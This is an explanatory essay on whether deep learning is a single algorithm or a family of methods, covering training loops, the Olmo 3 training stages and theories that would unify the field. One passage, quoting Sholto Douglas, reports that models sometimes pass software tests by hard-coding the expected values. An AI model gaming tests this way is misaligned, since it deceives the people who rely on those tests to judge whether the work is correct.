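# Is deep learning one algorithm or a family of methods, and what does the answer mean for general intelligence?

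## The claim that one algorithm was found, and how deep learning works

Deep learning is machine learning with models made of several layers of functions. Many familiar AI systems use it, from chatbots to the face recognition in phones. Programmers write a model with a very large number of adjustable settings, and a second program works out those settings from examples, so nobody writes down the rules for telling one face from another or continuing a sentence. People in the field describe deep learning either as a single algorithm, found once and then run on ever larger computers, or as a family of techniques with some parts in common.

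The best-known statement of the single-algorithm view comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. On 23 September 2024 he published *The Intelligence Age*, an essay on his personal website about the prosperity he expects from AI. He writes that the world came this far because "deep learning worked", and explains that "humanity discovered an algorithm that could really, truly learn any distribution of data". He adds that the more computing power and data the algorithm has, the better it gets at helping people solve hard problems.

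A distribution of data is how likely each possible item is. For written English, it would cover which sentences are common and which are rare. To learn it, a system has to assign roughly the right probabilities, including to sentences that weren't in its examples. Altman added in a parenthesis that the algorithm can really learn the underlying "rules" that produce the data. That is a stronger claim, because a program could predict tomorrow's high tide very well from past tide tables without containing anything that corresponds to the moon's gravity.

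Altman's sentence contains the claims that deep learning is one algorithm and that it can learn anything. Either could be true without the other. Fitting a straight line to points by least squares is one exact algorithm, but it can learn only straight lines. Conversely, a large collection of specialized methods, such as one for speech and another for chess, might together learn everything worth learning even though no single algorithm did.

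Altman based his forecast for superintelligence on both assertions. If one known procedure can learn anything and improves predictably with scale, most of the remaining work is construction. He wrote that the way is paved with compute, energy and human will, and he thought superintelligence possible within "a few thousand days", though he allowed that it might take longer. If each new ability instead requires a new method, the date of superintelligence depends on the pace of invention, which is much harder to extrapolate.

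Altman made the claim in a public essay, so it would be unfair to read it as a theorem. VentureBeat, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon, defends AI*, noted that he posted the essay on his own site rather than OpenAI's, and that some readers connected its timing with the company's attempt to raise more than $6 billion. Axios, in *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024), called it a manifesto and reported scepticism from more than one side. Altman conceded that people still have many details to figure out. But others hold a similar view. *Magna Alta Doctrina*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, attributes to a school of thought the belief that the brain owes its complexity to "surprisingly simple universal learning algorithms" working on a rich environment.

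The dispute involves general intelligence, the ability to perform and learn about as wide a range of tasks as people can. Some writers define it by what a system can already do and others by how readily it learns something new, and they disagree about whether physical tasks count. Superintelligence is a higher standard, and VentureBeat cites OpenAI's earlier description of it as AI that is "vastly smarter than humans". Michael Nielsen devoted an appendix of his online book *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* to the question *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?* He calls the idea bold and notes that many people think the variety of human thought rules it out. But he advises against a quick verdict, because many things in the history of science looked extremely complex only at first. His question is about intelligence itself, whereas Altman's claim is about learning. The difference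 is important because a simple way of learning could still produce something very complicated.

### What a deep network is

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review in *Nature*, defined deep-learning methods as those that learn representations of data at multiple levels. A stack of simple non-linear modules produces the levels, with each module turning the representation below it, starting with the raw input, into a slightly more abstract one. In a network that recognises objects in photographs, the first layer typically responds to edges at particular places and angles, the second to small arrangements of edges, the third to combinations that match parts of familiar objects, and later layers to the objects themselves. For decades, engineers had designed such features by hand, which took considerable expertise in each domain.

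Several layers help because a useful classifier has to ignore some very large differences between images and respond to some very small ones. LeCun and his co-authors give the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and surroundings may differ in almost every pixel, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose, on similar backgrounds, may be nearly identical. A classifier that works directly on pixels, with no layers between, could not group the two Samoyeds together and also separate them from the wolf.

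The same article contains both of the disputed descriptions, within a page of each other. It calls deep learning "a class of techniques", and it also says that the key aspect of deep learning is that a "general-purpose learning procedure", not a human engineer, produces the layers of features. Three of the field's most prominent researchers wrote the article, so the disagreement does not simply divide insiders from outsiders.

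The introduction to *Dive into Deep Learning*, an online textbook, compares a program's parameters to knobs. Parameters, also called weights, are adjustable numbers. Once their values are fixed, the program is a model, which takes an input, such as a snippet of sound, and returns an output, such as "yes, that was the wake word". The architecture is the arrangement of layers and connections, and it determines which functions the program can compute as its parameters are adjusted. A learning algorithm is the procedure that takes a dataset and returns a fitted model.

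Every deep learning system therefore involves two things that could reasonably be called algorithms: the fitted model, which is a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and the learning algorithm that produced it. Altman's claim concerns the learning algorithm, which can be short even when the model is enormous. According to LeCun and colleagues, a typical system by 2015 might have hundreds of millions of weights. The procedure for setting those weights fits in a paragraph.

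Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in the textbook *Deep Learning*, write a simple network as a chain of functions:

f(x) = f3(f2(f1(x)))

Here x is the input, f1 is the first layer, f2 the second and f3 the output layer. The length of the chain is the network's depth, which is where the name "deep learning" comes from. The training data show what the output layer should produce for each example, but not what f1 and f2 should produce. These two are therefore called hidden layers, and the learning algorithm has to determine how to use them.

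The layers cannot all be linear, meaning that they cannot all just multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results, because a chain of linear functions is itself a linear function. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrate this limit with the "exclusive or" problem. Given two inputs that are each 0 or 1, the task is to return 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The best linear model returns 0.5 for all four possible inputs, but a network with one hidden layer can solve the problem. In one solution, the hidden layer computes h1 = max(0, x1 + x2) and h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), and the output is h1 − 2·h2. For the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0. The function max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It was the most popular non-linear function for neural networks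 when LeCun and his co-authors wrote their review.

### How training works

The textbook gives a solution to "exclusive or" that was worked out by hand. Nobody can do that for millions of parameters, so a computer has to search for good values. The search needs two more ingredients, an objective and an optimiser. The objective is the quantity to be minimised or maximised in training, and it is usually called the loss when smaller is better. The optimiser is the rule that uses information about the loss to change the parameters.

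That information is a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if one increased each parameter slightly on its own. Training repeats a loop of four steps.

1. In the forward pass, the computer runs one or more examples through the layers and obtains the network's outputs.
2. It compares the outputs with the targets and computes the loss.
3. Backpropagation works backwards from the loss through the layers and computes the gradient.
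4. The optimiser moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

Backpropagation is an application of the chain rule from calculus. If a small change in x changes y at a certain rate, and a small change in y changes z at a certain rate, then x changes z at the product of the two rates. Backpropagation starts at the loss and multiplies these rates layer by layer, back to the first parameters. Because it stores and reuses intermediate results, it needs about as much computation as the forward pass. A naive calculation might repeat the same work so many times that it would be impractical for a complicated network. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that backpropagation is often misunderstood. It only computes the gradient, which the optimiser then uses to adjust the parameters. In principle, it can find the derivatives of any function that has them, not just those of neural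 networks.

The most basic optimiser in common use is stochastic gradient descent. Computing the exact gradient over billions of training examples would take too long for a single step, so the computer estimates it from a small random batch of one to a few hundred examples. It then multiplies the estimate by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameters. LeCun (2016), in lecture slides for the Collège de France, compared the process to walking in foggy mountains and following the steepest way down to reach a village in the valley. The walker can see only the slope underfoot, and the algorithm's estimate of that slope is slightly wrong at each step because it comes from a small sample.

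One step with numbers shows how the parts fit together. Take a network with one input, one hidden unit and two parameters:

y = w2 · max(0, w1 · x)

The training set is a single example, with input x = 2 and target 3. The parameters start at w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 1, the loss is ½(y − 3)², and the learning rate is 0.1.

In the forward pass, the hidden unit receives 0.5 · 2 = 1, which is positive and so passes through unchanged. The output is 1 · 1 = 1. The target is 3, so the loss is ½(1 − 3)² = 2.

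The backward pass starts with the loss, which changes with the output at the rate y − 3 = −2, so raising the output would lower the loss. The output changes with w2 at a rate equal to the hidden value, 1, so the gradient for w2 is −2 · 1 = −2. The gradient for w1 is the product of −2 and three other rates: the output changes with the hidden value at the rate w2 = 1, the ReLU has slope 1 for positive inputs, and its input changes with w1 at the rate x = 2. The gradient for w1 is therefore −2 · 1 · 1 · 2 = −4.

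Both gradients are negative, so both parameters should go up. Subtracting 0.1 times each gradient gives w1 = 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and w2 = 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. With these values the hidden unit gives 1.8, the output is 2.16, and the loss falls from 2 to about 0.35. A second pass through the loop brings the output almost to the target.

| | w1 | w2 | Hidden value | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
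| After one update | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.16 | 0.35 |
| After two updates | 1.10 | 1.35 | 2.20 | 2.98 | 0.0003 |

A real training run does the same thing with far more parameters and examples. Even this toy network shows how much the outcome depends on choices made outside the loop. With a learning rate of 1 instead of 0.1, the first update overshoots to w1 = 4.5 and w2 = 3, the output jumps to 27 and the loss rises from 2 to 288. With a starting value of w1 = −0.5, the hidden unit receives a negative number and returns zero. Both gradients are then zero, and the network never learns from this example, however long the loop runs. Goodfellow and colleagues list this as a drawback of the ReLU and describe variants that avoid it.

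The toy network also bears on Altman's remark about underlying rules. If training brings the loss to zero, the network computes y = 1.5 · x for positive inputs, because its architecture permits only a multiple of x. For an input of 4 it returns 6, but if the rule that produced the example was "add one", the right answer is 5. Both rules fit the single example, so the architecture determined which one the network learned. More data would expose the error, but this network could not correct it, because no setting of its two parameters adds one to every positive input.

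A low training loss shows that the optimiser has fitted the model to its training examples. It doesn't show that the model has learned a pattern that also holds for new examples, which is called generalisation. Practitioners therefore judge a model on a test set of examples that were kept out of training. *Dive into Deep Learning* compares training and test performance to results on practice exams and the real exam, which a student who has memorised the practice questions may still fail.

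### A recipe with replaceable parts

Goodfellow and colleagues write that nearly every deep learning algorithm follows what they call a fairly simple recipe, combining a dataset, a cost function (another name for the loss), an optimisation procedure and a model. One can replace any of the four "mostly independently from the others" to get a wide range of algorithms.

Their first example is linear regression, which fits a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, to data. The dataset consists of inputs and targets, the model is linear, the cost function penalises errors, and the optimisation procedure finds the best parameters in one step by solving an equation. The equation still has an exact solution if the cost function includes a term that penalises large weights. If the model is non-linear, however, there is usually no exact solution, and the designer has to use a procedure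 that improves the parameters step by step, such as gradient descent.

The qualifier "mostly" is needed because a change in one part can force a change in another. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives another example. Somebody who builds a classifier usually cares about the share of examples it gets wrong, but this error rate is hard to optimise directly because it moves in jumps, and a tiny change in a parameter usually leaves it unchanged. Practitioners train on a smoother substitute instead, so the quantity they minimise depends partly on what the optimiser can handle.

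The recipe also covers methods outside deep learning, such as linear regression, which has no hidden layers. Goodfellow and colleagues fit most of machine learning into the same four parts, including k-means clustering, which sorts data points into groups around moving centres, and decision trees, which classify by a series of branching questions. Those two need special optimisers because their cost functions have flat regions where gradient-based optimisers don't work. They recommend the recipe for this breadth, since it lets a student see one taxonomy of related methods instead of a long list of unrelated ones. But if the recipe is "the algorithm" that humanity discovered, it includes methods that nobody would credit with the success of deep learning.

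Stochastic gradient descent looks like a better candidate. The same textbook states that nearly all of deep learning runs on this "one very important algorithm", which is about as close to Altman's wording as the technical literature comes. But it also describes stochastic gradient descent as the main way to train large linear models on very large datasets, so the algorithm that deep learning methods share most widely does not distinguish them from other methods. Vicente (2019) argues in *The many faces of deep learning* that deep learning is distinguished by its choice of model, one of the four components of a machine learning algorithm. Its models are functions built by composing a number of adjustable non-linear functions. *Dive into Deep Learning* also describes the models as the principal difference from classical approaches.

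These observations make the phrase "one algorithm" awkward. The most widely shared algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, is not specific to deep learning. Layered models are, but they are a class of functions, not an algorithm. It is more defensible to describe deep learning as a combination of layered models, backpropagation to compute gradients, and an optimiser that uses them to reduce the loss. This combination is recognisable, and it did replace a great deal of hand-crafted engineering. Designers still have to choose the layers, data, objective and variant of the optimiser, and they have tried many of each.

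In a Facebook post in January 2018, *Differentiable Programming*, Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the *Nature* review, declared "deep learning" dead as a buzz-phrase and proposed "differentiable programming" in its place (LeCun, 2018). He acknowledged that this was "little more than a rebranding" of a modern collection of techniques, just as "deep learning" had been a rebranding of neural networks with more than two layers. He cared more about the change in practice. People were building a new kind of software by assembling networks from blocks with adjustable parameters and training them from examples with gradients. Increasingly they wrote these networks with loops and conditions, like ordinary programs, so that the structure of the computation could change with each input.

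LeCun did not coin the term "differentiable programming". The blogger bonotake (2019), in *Origin of differentiable programming*, recalled seeing it on the web around 2017 and found it a little embarrassing that people credited LeCun with it. Not everyone accepted that it means the same as deep learning. The developers of Flux, a machine learning library, argued in *What Is Differentiable Programming?* (2019) that it goes in the opposite direction, away from models with ever more parameters and towards simpler ones that exploit the known structure of a problem.

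LeCun's description is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single discovery. If deep learning is a way of writing programs whose numbers a computer can tune, then calling it one algorithm is a little like calling programming one algorithm. The programs share a technique, but a great deal depends on what people write with it. LeCun was also far less confident than Altman about where deep learning leads. He ended his post by saying that "true" AI would require other concepts in addition to differentiable programming.

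### Three senses of "one algorithm"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "algorithm", which people use in at least three senses.

In the strict sense, an algorithm is a procedure in which every step is exactly defined. Two programmers who follow it on the same data get the same result, or the same range of results if the procedure draws random numbers. The toy example above is an algorithm once its starting values, learning rate and stopping rule are specified. Deep learning as a whole is not an algorithm in this sense, because a programmer would not know from the name alone what to write.

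People also use the word "algorithm" for a template, meaning a procedure with open slots. The training loop in deep learning is a template with slots for the data, the architecture, the objective and the optimiser. It becomes an exact algorithm only when somebody has filled every slot, down to details such as the learning rate, and different choices give different algorithms. Braising is similarly one cooking method, but a cook still has to choose the ingredients, the temperature and the time.

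In its broadest sense, "deep learning" means a field of research, including its shared software, rules of thumb and techniques. LeCun's phrase "modern collection" refers to deep learning in this sense. A field can keep its name while changing its methods completely, so its successes over ten years need not come from any one procedure.

Altman's essay moves between these senses. An algorithm that humanity "discovered" sounds like an exact procedure, or at least a template. A few lines later he writes that "we will solve the remaining problems", which is a forecast about what people in the field will do.

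The claim that deep learning can learn anything also depends on which sense of "deep learning" is meant. If it means an exact procedure, the claim is a definite mathematical one, that this procedure will find the pattern in data from any source. If it means the template, the claim is that some way of filling the slots will work for every kind of data, though somebody still has to find it. If it means the field, the claim is a bet that researchers will eventually come up with a method for every problem. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. For instance, a proof that some network could represent a pattern is little evidence that a given optimiser will find it, and researchers' past inventions are no evidence that the next problem can be solved without a new one.

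The template is the meaning of "one algorithm" closest to practitioners' ordinary usage, and Goodfellow and colleagues give it respectable support. How much the phrase explains depends on how much the components that fill the template differ between systems, and on how much of the success comes from the training loop rather than from what people put into it.

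## What differs between one deep learning system and another

Designers choose very different data, architectures, objectives and optimisers for the training loop, and they also add procedures that don't use gradient descent. An image classifier, an image generator, a game player and a language model are good test cases because all four use layered networks and get their gradients from backpropagation.

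### Four systems, slot by slot

A convolutional image classifier sorts photographs into a fixed list of categories. Microsoft researchers published a well-known one, ResNet, in 2015. They trained it on about 1.28 million photographs that people had labelled with 1,000 categories. Each convolutional layer applies the same small grids of weights at every position in the image, so a pattern triggers the same response wherever it appears. Hernández, Millerioux and Amigó (2022), in *Differentiable programming: Generalization, characterization and limitations of deep learning*, treat this as a way for the designer to build in the prior knowledge that an object stays the same object when it moves. They argue that solving a specific problem requires such restrictions on what a network can represent.

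The classifier returns a probability for each category. Its objective is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −log p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label y for the image x. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 when this probability is 0.9 and 4.6 when it is 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The ResNet team minimised this loss by stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one.

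A diffusion image generator starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a picture remains. To train one, a program takes a real image x₀, picks a step t at random and mixes the image with random noise ε:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

The number a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t grows, so later steps contain more noise and less image. The network receives x_t and t, and has to estimate the noise:

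L = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

In this formula, ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise, and the loss is the squared distance between that estimate and the actual noise. Nobody has to label the data, because the program added the noise itself and so already has the correct answer. Ho, Jain and Abbeel used this loss in an influential 2020 paper, with 1,000 noise levels and an architecture called a U-Net, which shrinks the image to a coarse summary and expands it again. Their optimiser was Adam, which gives each parameter its own step size, based on running averages of its recent gradients and their squares. They ran the trained network 1,000 times in a row to generate each picture.

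AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go with a separate network for each game. It started from the rules and generated its training data during training by playing against itself. Each network takes a board position and returns a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

AlphaZero does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It first runs a tree search of 800 simulations, each of which follows a line of moves to a new position and evaluates it with the network. The search favours moves that have led to good positions, that the network considers likely and that it has tried less often. The share of simulations that went through each move gives a new set of probabilities π(a), which is usually better than the network's own. When the game ends with result z, the loss for each position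 is:

L = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term trains the value to match the result, and the second trains the move probabilities to match those from the search. The third penalises large weights, where θ is the set of all parameters and c is a small constant. Programmers wrote the search by hand, and it contributes a great deal to the system's strength. DeepMind tested AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, at Go with and without search. The network alone reached 3,055 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and the network with search reached 5,185. A player 2,000 points behind would almost never win a game.

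A large language model, finally, begins by learning to predict text. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network estimates the probability of each token from those before it:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

T is the number of tokens in the passage, and x_t is now the token at position t. The usual architecture is the transformer, in which each position can draw directly on earlier ones through attention. Hernández and his co-authors explain that in the older recurrent networks, information from an early input has to pass through every step in between. A common optimiser is AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence used it for all six language models in *K2-Horizon* (2026).

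| | Image classifier (ResNet) | Image generator (diffusion) | Game player (AlphaZero) | Language model (first stage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Photographs with human labels | Images plus random noise | Games against itself | Text |
| Architecture | Convolutional network | U-Net | Convolutional network with two outputs | Transformer |
| Objective | Cross-entropy with the label | Squared error of the noise estimate | Squared error of the value, plus cross-entropy with the search | Cross-entropy with the next token |
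| Optimiser | Gradient descent with momentum | Adam | Gradient descent with momentum | AdamW |
| Outside gradient descent | Random cropping and flipping of images | Repeated denoising, averaging of weights | Tree search | Filtering of text, averaging of weights |

The objectives are more similar than their formulas make them look. Three of them use cross-entropy. The diffusion model's squared error is closely related, because it equals a negative log-probability, apart from constants, when errors follow a bell curve. The objectives differ mainly in where their targets come from: human labellers, a random number generator, a search procedure or the next word on a web page. A designer who knows the template still has to find a source of targets, and for AlphaZero that required search, a quite different kind of algorithm.

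### How the objective changes while a language model trains

Developers of language models usually change the objective several times while training the same network. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in unusual detail, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions of its models along with the finished ones.

In the first stage, pretraining, the team trained the 32-billion-parameter model with the next-token loss on 5.5 trillion tokens from web pages, academic papers, code and other sources. It then used the same loss to train the model on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, programming and question answering. The team ran this second phase twice, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the weights of the two resulting models. On a group of mathematics benchmarks, the score rose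 from 48.4 to 66.8 in one run and 65.4 in the other. The averaged model scored 69.7.

Each run added less than 2% to the amount of training text, so the choice of data evidently mattered a great deal, although the learning rate also fell to zero during this phase and may explain part of the improvement. The averaging also improved the model, even though it didn't involve computing a gradient.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, or training on examples of good answers. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but developers usually score its predictions only on the answer, not the question. Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.25 million examples, many of which contained long step-by-step reasoning. Other language models wrote most of these answers, and the team used automatic checks to remove many of the wrong ones.

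After this comes training on preferences. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) summarises the rest of the procedure: the language model produces an answer, the reward model gives it a score, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. A common form of the objective, which training tries to make large, is:

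J = average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π(y | x) is the probability that the current model gives that answer, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a frozen copy from before this stage gives it. The second term discourages the model from drifting too far from the copy, and β sets how strongly.

The Olmo team instead used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs neither a reward model nor fresh answers during training. It works on pairs that consist of a preferred answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r. In its standard form the loss is:

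L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ) − log( π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ) ] )

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. For the 200,000 pairs in this stage, the team took each preferred answer from a strong model and each rejected answer from a much weaker one, relying on the difference in quality instead of human rankings.

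One of their experiments compares two training methods on the same preferred answers, starting from a development version of the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. Continued ordinary fine-tuning on those answers alone lowered the average score on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO, which paired each answer with a worse one, raised the average from 70.3 to 72.9. The difference therefore came from the change in objective and the worse answers that DPO used for comparison.

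The last stage is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model generates several answers to each of about 105,000 prompts, and a program called a verifier scores them. The verifier compares mathematical results with a reference answer and runs tests on code. Open-ended chat answers can't be checked this way, so another language model grades them between 0 and 1.

The score of each answer counts relative to the others in its group:

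A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

If the model generates eight answers to a problem and two are correct, the mean reward is 0.25. The correct answers get an advantage A of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group has nothing to teach, so the team removed such groups. The core of the objective, which training again tries to make large, is:

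J = average over tokens of min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) · A )

For each token, ρ is its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that generated the answer. Training makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely. The clip function limits ρ to a narrow range around 1, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability too much at once. The full formula also corrects for small differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them. Backpropagation runs only through the network's probabilities, so the verifier needs no gradient.

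The loop still ends with a gradient step, but Ettinger and colleagues estimate that they used about five times as much computation to generate answers as to train on them. The 32-billion-parameter model's scores show that the stages affected its abilities differently.

| Benchmark | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | After longer reinforcement learning |
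|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |

The model got better at mathematics at every stage of training. Preference training made it better at chat and slightly worse at following precise instructions, and reinforcement learning reversed both changes. These differences would be hard to predict from the fact that all the stages use gradient descent.

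Other developers arrange the stages differently. For its largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, the K2 Team did reinforcement learning first. It trained five separate experts, including one for search and one for scientific reasoning, merged their weights into a single model in a few minutes, and then fine-tuned that model on examples. Its smallest model went through a different sequence, and the team writes that its recipes differ most across model sizes in this part of training. During pretraining, a monitoring program could restart a run or return it to an earlier state when the loss became abnormal.

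Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, was also referring to these later stages when he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in May 2025 that there was now proof of "an algorithm" that could reach expert human performance "given the right feedback loop". He said that reinforcement learning on language models had finally worked, but he thought the proof was conclusive only in competitive programming and mathematics. In his view, earlier training on human feedback had brought answers closer to what people wanted but had not necessarily made models better at hard problems.

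Eight months earlier, Altman had used the same word for deep learning as a whole. The two remarks are only loosely consistent, because if reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards was the breakthrough, the deep learning of a few years earlier lacked something that researchers still had to work out. Douglas's condition about feedback is also hard to meet. He pointed out that even software tests are imperfect, since models sometimes pass them by writing the expected value directly into the code. Developers have since extended the method well beyond his two examples. The K2 Team's experts, for instance, trained with search engines and simulated users, but each environment needed its own way to score success.

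### Deep networks without end-to-end backpropagation

All the systems described so far compute gradients by backpropagation through the whole network. Defining deep learning as fitting layered models to data does not require this, and researchers have trained deep networks without it.

Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa trained multilayer networks in the Soviet Union in the 1960s. Each unit took two inputs and computed a quadratic polynomial with six coefficients, which they calculated directly by least squares instead of using gradient descent. They then tested the units on separate data, discarded the worst ones and used the outputs of the rest as inputs to a new layer. They added layers until the error on the separate data stopped falling. This procedure determined the network's depth as well as its weights, and it did not pass error signals backwards between layers.

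Deep belief networks, which Hinton, Osindero and Teh introduced in 2006, also grow one layer at a time. Each layer learns to model the activity of the one below it, without labels. The rule for the weight between a lower unit v and an upper unit h is:

change in w = η ( ⟨v h⟩_data − ⟨v h⟩_reconstruction )

The brackets stand for the average product of the two activities, first on real data and then on the network's own reconstruction of the data, and η is the learning rate. Once a layer has finished learning, its activity becomes the data for the next layer. Many researchers used this method to find good starting weights and then trained the whole stack by backpropagation. They later found that large networks could learn without this first step, and mostly dropped it.

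Evolution strategies need no backward pass at all. The computer makes many copies of the network, adds different random noise ε_i to the parameters of each, and measures the reward F_i that each copy earns. It then moves the original parameters towards the noise that did well:

θ ← θ + α · (1 / nσ) · Σ F_i ε_i

Here n is the number of copies, σ the size of the noise and α the learning rate. OpenAI researchers reported in 2017 that this method could teach a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes on 1,440 processor cores. The formula gives a noisy estimate of a gradient, so evolution strategies replace backpropagation but still follow a gradient. The estimate usually requires many more trials than backpropagation, which is a serious drawback for large networks with a differentiable loss.

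These cases show that a system can count as deep learning without using backpropagation, at least under the broad definition. They are much weaker evidence that backpropagation is unnecessary in practice, because none of the four systems in the comparison relies on a substitute for it.

Machines can also help design the parts that differ between deep learning systems. In *Nature* in 2025, Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported using a machine to discover a rule for reinforcement learning. A second network produced the targets that game-playing agents learned from, and the researchers adjusted this network so that the agents would earn more reward. The resulting rule beat the best human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games, and it also worked well in environments that had not been used to discover it.

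This result can support either side of the argument. The agents still followed gradients towards their targets, and the second network also learned by gradient descent, so the template was flexible enough to help design one of its own components. But the researchers searched for a new rule because the choice of rule matters. If machines do more of this searching, the methods inside the template could become more varied.

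### When two procedures are the same algorithm

How many algorithms deep learning includes depends on which differences count. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise rule can settle such questions in general. Their best-known example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, and another divides and keeps the remainder. To find that the greatest common divisor of 21 and 6 is 3, the first version needs four subtractions and the second needs two divisions. Euclid wrote down something close to the subtraction version and most people today give the division version, but both are called the Euclidean algorithm.

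Whether two programs count as the same algorithm can also depend on the purpose. Somebody who programs small devices may regard them as different because one needs much more memory, while a mathematician who wants to use the underlying idea in a proof may not care. Small changes also add up. Quicksort, a popular sorting method, picks one element as a pivot and divides the rest into smaller and larger ones. Using the median of a sample of three elements as the pivot seems a minor variation, and so does using the median of five. But if the sample grows to include the whole list, finding the pivot is almost as hard as sorting, and few people would still call the method quicksort.

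An optimiser's momentum is a number that a programmer can set to 0 or higher, and at 0 the method is plain stochastic gradient descent. A setting of 0.001 hardly changes the path of training, whereas the common setting of 0.9 changes it considerably. No value marks the point at which one algorithm becomes another.

Some authors are more optimistic about defining an algorithm. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) proposes to identify an algorithm with a set of execution traces, or records of how a computation proceeds, so two programs with different code can express the same algorithm. Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, measures a distance between programs instead of asking whether they express the same algorithm. Roughly, two programs are close if a chain of simple rewriting steps, none of which changes what the program computes, leads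 from one to the other. Doubrovinski proves that this distance has no upper limit and that, for most functions of interest, no program can even approximate it.

Doubrovinski's distance applies only to programs that compute the same function, but most deep learning procedures compute different ones. Adam and gradient descent with momentum will generally return different models, even from the same network, data and starting weights. The procedures that produced ResNet and Olmo 3 don't accept the same kind of data. The cases that Blass and colleagues find difficult therefore mostly involve procedures that are more alike than the systems compared here.

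Their paper contains a better precedent for the single-algorithm view. They consider it open to debate whether quicksort is one algorithm or a different one for each kind of item and each ordering. Most programmers would probably call it one algorithm that takes the ordering as an input. Deep learning could be one algorithm in the same way, with the data, architecture and objective as inputs. The comparison fails because a single proof shows that quicksort sorts a list correctly under any consistent ordering, while the training loop has no such guarantee. It may diverge, stall, or fit the training data and fail on everything else, and much of the skill in the field lies in finding combinations of inputs that avoid these failures.

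### The case for unity

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious argument that deep learning is a unified subject. It divides a deep learning system into nearly the same four slots and concedes that deep learning is "not a single recipe followed exactly every time". It bases its argument on behaviour that different systems share.

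Deep learning systems differ partly in their architecture. Researchers argued for years about whether convolutional networks or transformers were better at recognising images. Simon and colleagues cite comparisons in which the two performed about equally well when they had the same computing power, amount of data and training recipe. Diffusion models built on U-Nets and on transformers even generated nearly identical pictures when they started from the same random noise, although neither was trained to imitate the other.

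Similar evidence comes from inside the networks. Networks with different starting weights, sizes or training tasks often develop similar internal representations of their inputs. This holds to some extent even between language models and vision models, and the similarity tends to increase as the models get better. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how far the pattern extends, and that the result depends heavily on the measure of similarity.

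The K2 Team trained four language models on the same 22 trillion tokens and scaled their settings together. The models differed almost tenfold in size, and one of them activated only a fraction of its parameters for each token. Their loss curves were nearly identical after the team rescaled them to a common range. The best learning rate fell roughly with the inverse square root of the number of parameters. We would hope to find regularities like these if a simple theory applied to many networks.

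Simon and colleagues compare the theory they expect to mechanics in physics. The analogy is helpful, but it also limits what their argument can prove. Steam engines and refrigerators obey the same laws of thermodynamics but are different machines. Similarly, a common theory of learning would explain why many procedures behave alike, but it would not show that they are the same procedure.

They also suggest that networks resemble one another partly because the data do. Images and sounds share certain statistical patterns, and a few words account for much of any text. If the data lead different architectures to the same solution, then the similarity between the systems comes partly from the world the data describe rather than from the algorithm.

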